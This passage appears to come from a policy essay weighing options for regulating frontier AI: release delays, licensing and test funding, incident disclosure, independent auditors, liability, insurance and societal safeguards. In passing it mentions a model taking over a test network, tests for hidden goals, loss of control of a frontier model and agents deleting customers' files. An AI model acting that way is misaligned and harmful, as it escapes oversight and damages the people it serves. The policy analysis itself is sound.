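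The claim that nobody can show safety is too broad. A developer can show that a weak model is nowhere near being able to take over a network, and the bank can confine its agent to one customer's account. Taken literally, the claim would also have kept the first ChatGPT off the market, since nobody could prove that it was safe. Advocates of waiting therefore need a way to identify the dangerous systems. Selecting them by ability would depend on the tests these advocates distrust, and selecting them by computing power may miss most of the latest Claude models.

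Delaying a model's release also harms people. Patients wait longer for drugs that AI might help discover, and software companies leave flaws unfixed that a better model would have found. This is a strong objection to a long pause but a weaker one to a short delay, because people could keep using existing models and would lose only the improvement. The people at risk from a pandemic also never agreed to that risk, whereas users can decide not to buy the product.

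The premise that waiting helps may be the hardest to defend. It holds only if somebody does the research in the meantime and rivals wait too. Johnson says a moratorium would end the United States' lead over China, and open models are only months behind closed ones. Pachocki's limits would use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but notes that this one doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A developer could stay within the limit and still make its model much more dangerous.

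### "The tests are too weak to carry a licence"

Altman wanted Congress to give the Commerce Department more money for testing, along with experts in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. Stanciuc sums up the request as capacity to evaluate models without authority to block them. The best argument for that combination also starts from weak tests:

1. An official approval is only as good as the tests behind it.
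2. The tests can't reliably tell safe models from dangerous ones.
3. People would trust an approved model more than the tests justify.
4. Public money would improve the tests without creating that false confidence.

The first premise leaves out most of what a regulator could ask for. A licence could require containment, monitoring and a safety case, and it could limit a model to certain customers. Britain's safety regime for offshore oil and gas works roughly like this, and it doesn't rely on a single test to show that a platform is safe.

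Plenty of evidence suggests that tests are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest survey of public models, concludes that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are getting harder to measure. But tests are much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out; for example, GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest network. A regulator could refuse to license a model that showed such an ability until its developer had strong safeguards. Deciding what counts as strong is difficult because AISI has found weaknesses in every system whose safeguards it has tested.

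Approval can create dangerous false confidence, as the certified Boeing 737 MAX showed. Whether that danger outweighs the benefit of approval depends on how many dangerous models the tests miss. Suppose 10 out of 100 new models are dangerous and the test catches six of them. Approval then cuts the number of dangerous models on the market from ten to four. It does more harm than good only if misplaced trust makes each of those four more than 2.5 times as harmful as it would otherwise have been, which seems unlikely. If the test catches only one, nine get through, and an 11% increase in the harm from each would cancel the benefit. The test will also delay some of the 90 safe models, which is a drawback even when approval works well.

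Nobody knows where current tests fall between one in ten and six in ten, and the figure surely differs between tests for hacking and tests for hidden goals. Approval based on tests of hacking ability therefore looks much easier to defend than approval based on tests of alignment. An agency could also limit false confidence by saying what it hasn't checked. AISI already declines to call any system "safe".

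The case for funding is strong. Congress's earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the American testing centre, ten times its present budget, and King wants Congress to invest in it even though the FRONTIER Act leaves it out. But Congress doesn't have to choose between funding the centre and giving it authority. Without authority, even a centre with excellent staff couldn't stop a developer from withholding a model or releasing one that failed its tests. Altman's preference is understandable but suspiciously convenient, since his company would need the approvals, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

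### Rules that ask less of the tests

Requiring developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents might seem the easiest compromise, and data from other industries suggest it would have modest benefits. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues found in 2011 that American laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches cut the resulting identity theft by about 6%. A 2017 study by Hans Christensen and colleagues found that when Congress made listed mining companies include their safety records in their financial reports, injuries at their mines fell by about 13% compared with other mines. Both studies concern harms that happen often enough to count, and the companies knew when one had happened.

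An AI developer may not know that an incident has happened, as OpenAI's slow response to its agents' messages showed, and it can't report what it hasn't recognised. Whitford (2026) points out in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* that lawmakers also have to deal with serious accidents in testing and training that pose no *imminent* catastrophic risk. Regulators could learn from these near misses. The FRONTIER Act covers them better than the Kill Switch Act because it counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident. Employees could report some of the incidents that companies don't, but *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the FRONTIER Act, criticises the bill for letting them report to the government without protecting their jobs. The longer draft of the bill had protected them.

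Companies can volunteer information too. Anthropic now publishes figures on how much of its research AI does and how well it oversees its agents. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give embedded outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. But Anthropic still decides what the public sees, as its redactions to METR's October assessment showed. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a legal right to unredacted records, which is probably its most useful provision.

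It would still let each developer choose its verifier, despite good evidence against doing so. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a randomised experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and had their work spot-checked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Smokestack emissions are far easier to measure than a model's intentions, so AI auditors would have more room to bias their findings. Congress could copy the Gujarat arrangement at little cost.

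Under liability law, developers can sell a product first, and courts judge its safety only after someone gets hurt. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that the developer was careless. Weak safety tests make this harder, because a developer can answer that it did what everyone else did. Under strict liability, the victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness but would still have to show that the AI caused the harm. Liability's effect on safety is uncertain. American soldiers can't sue over treatment in military hospitals, and Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found in 2019 that this immunity cut spending on their care by about 5% without measurably worse results for patients.

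If developers are liable for harm, their insurers could inspect AI systems before covering them, as American boiler insurers did with boilers in the nineteenth century. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous. Insurers had no such record of nuclear accidents, and in 1957 Congress capped the liability of nuclear operators partly because private insurers wouldn't cover the full risk. With frontier AI, insurers may be able to build a record of common failures, such as agents deleting customers' files, but not of rare disasters, such as a model helping someone start a pandemic.

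Society can also prepare for models that nobody managed to check. Hospitals can keep backups, DNA companies can screen orders, and software makers can fix flaws before attackers find them. These measures protect people whichever model an attacker uses, including one from a developer outside the law's reach. Changing the default passwords was enough to protect the water utility in Monterrey, and the utility didn't need to know the model's test scores to do it. But one case can't show how much such precautions would help against a stronger model, and better passwords won't stop a biological virus.
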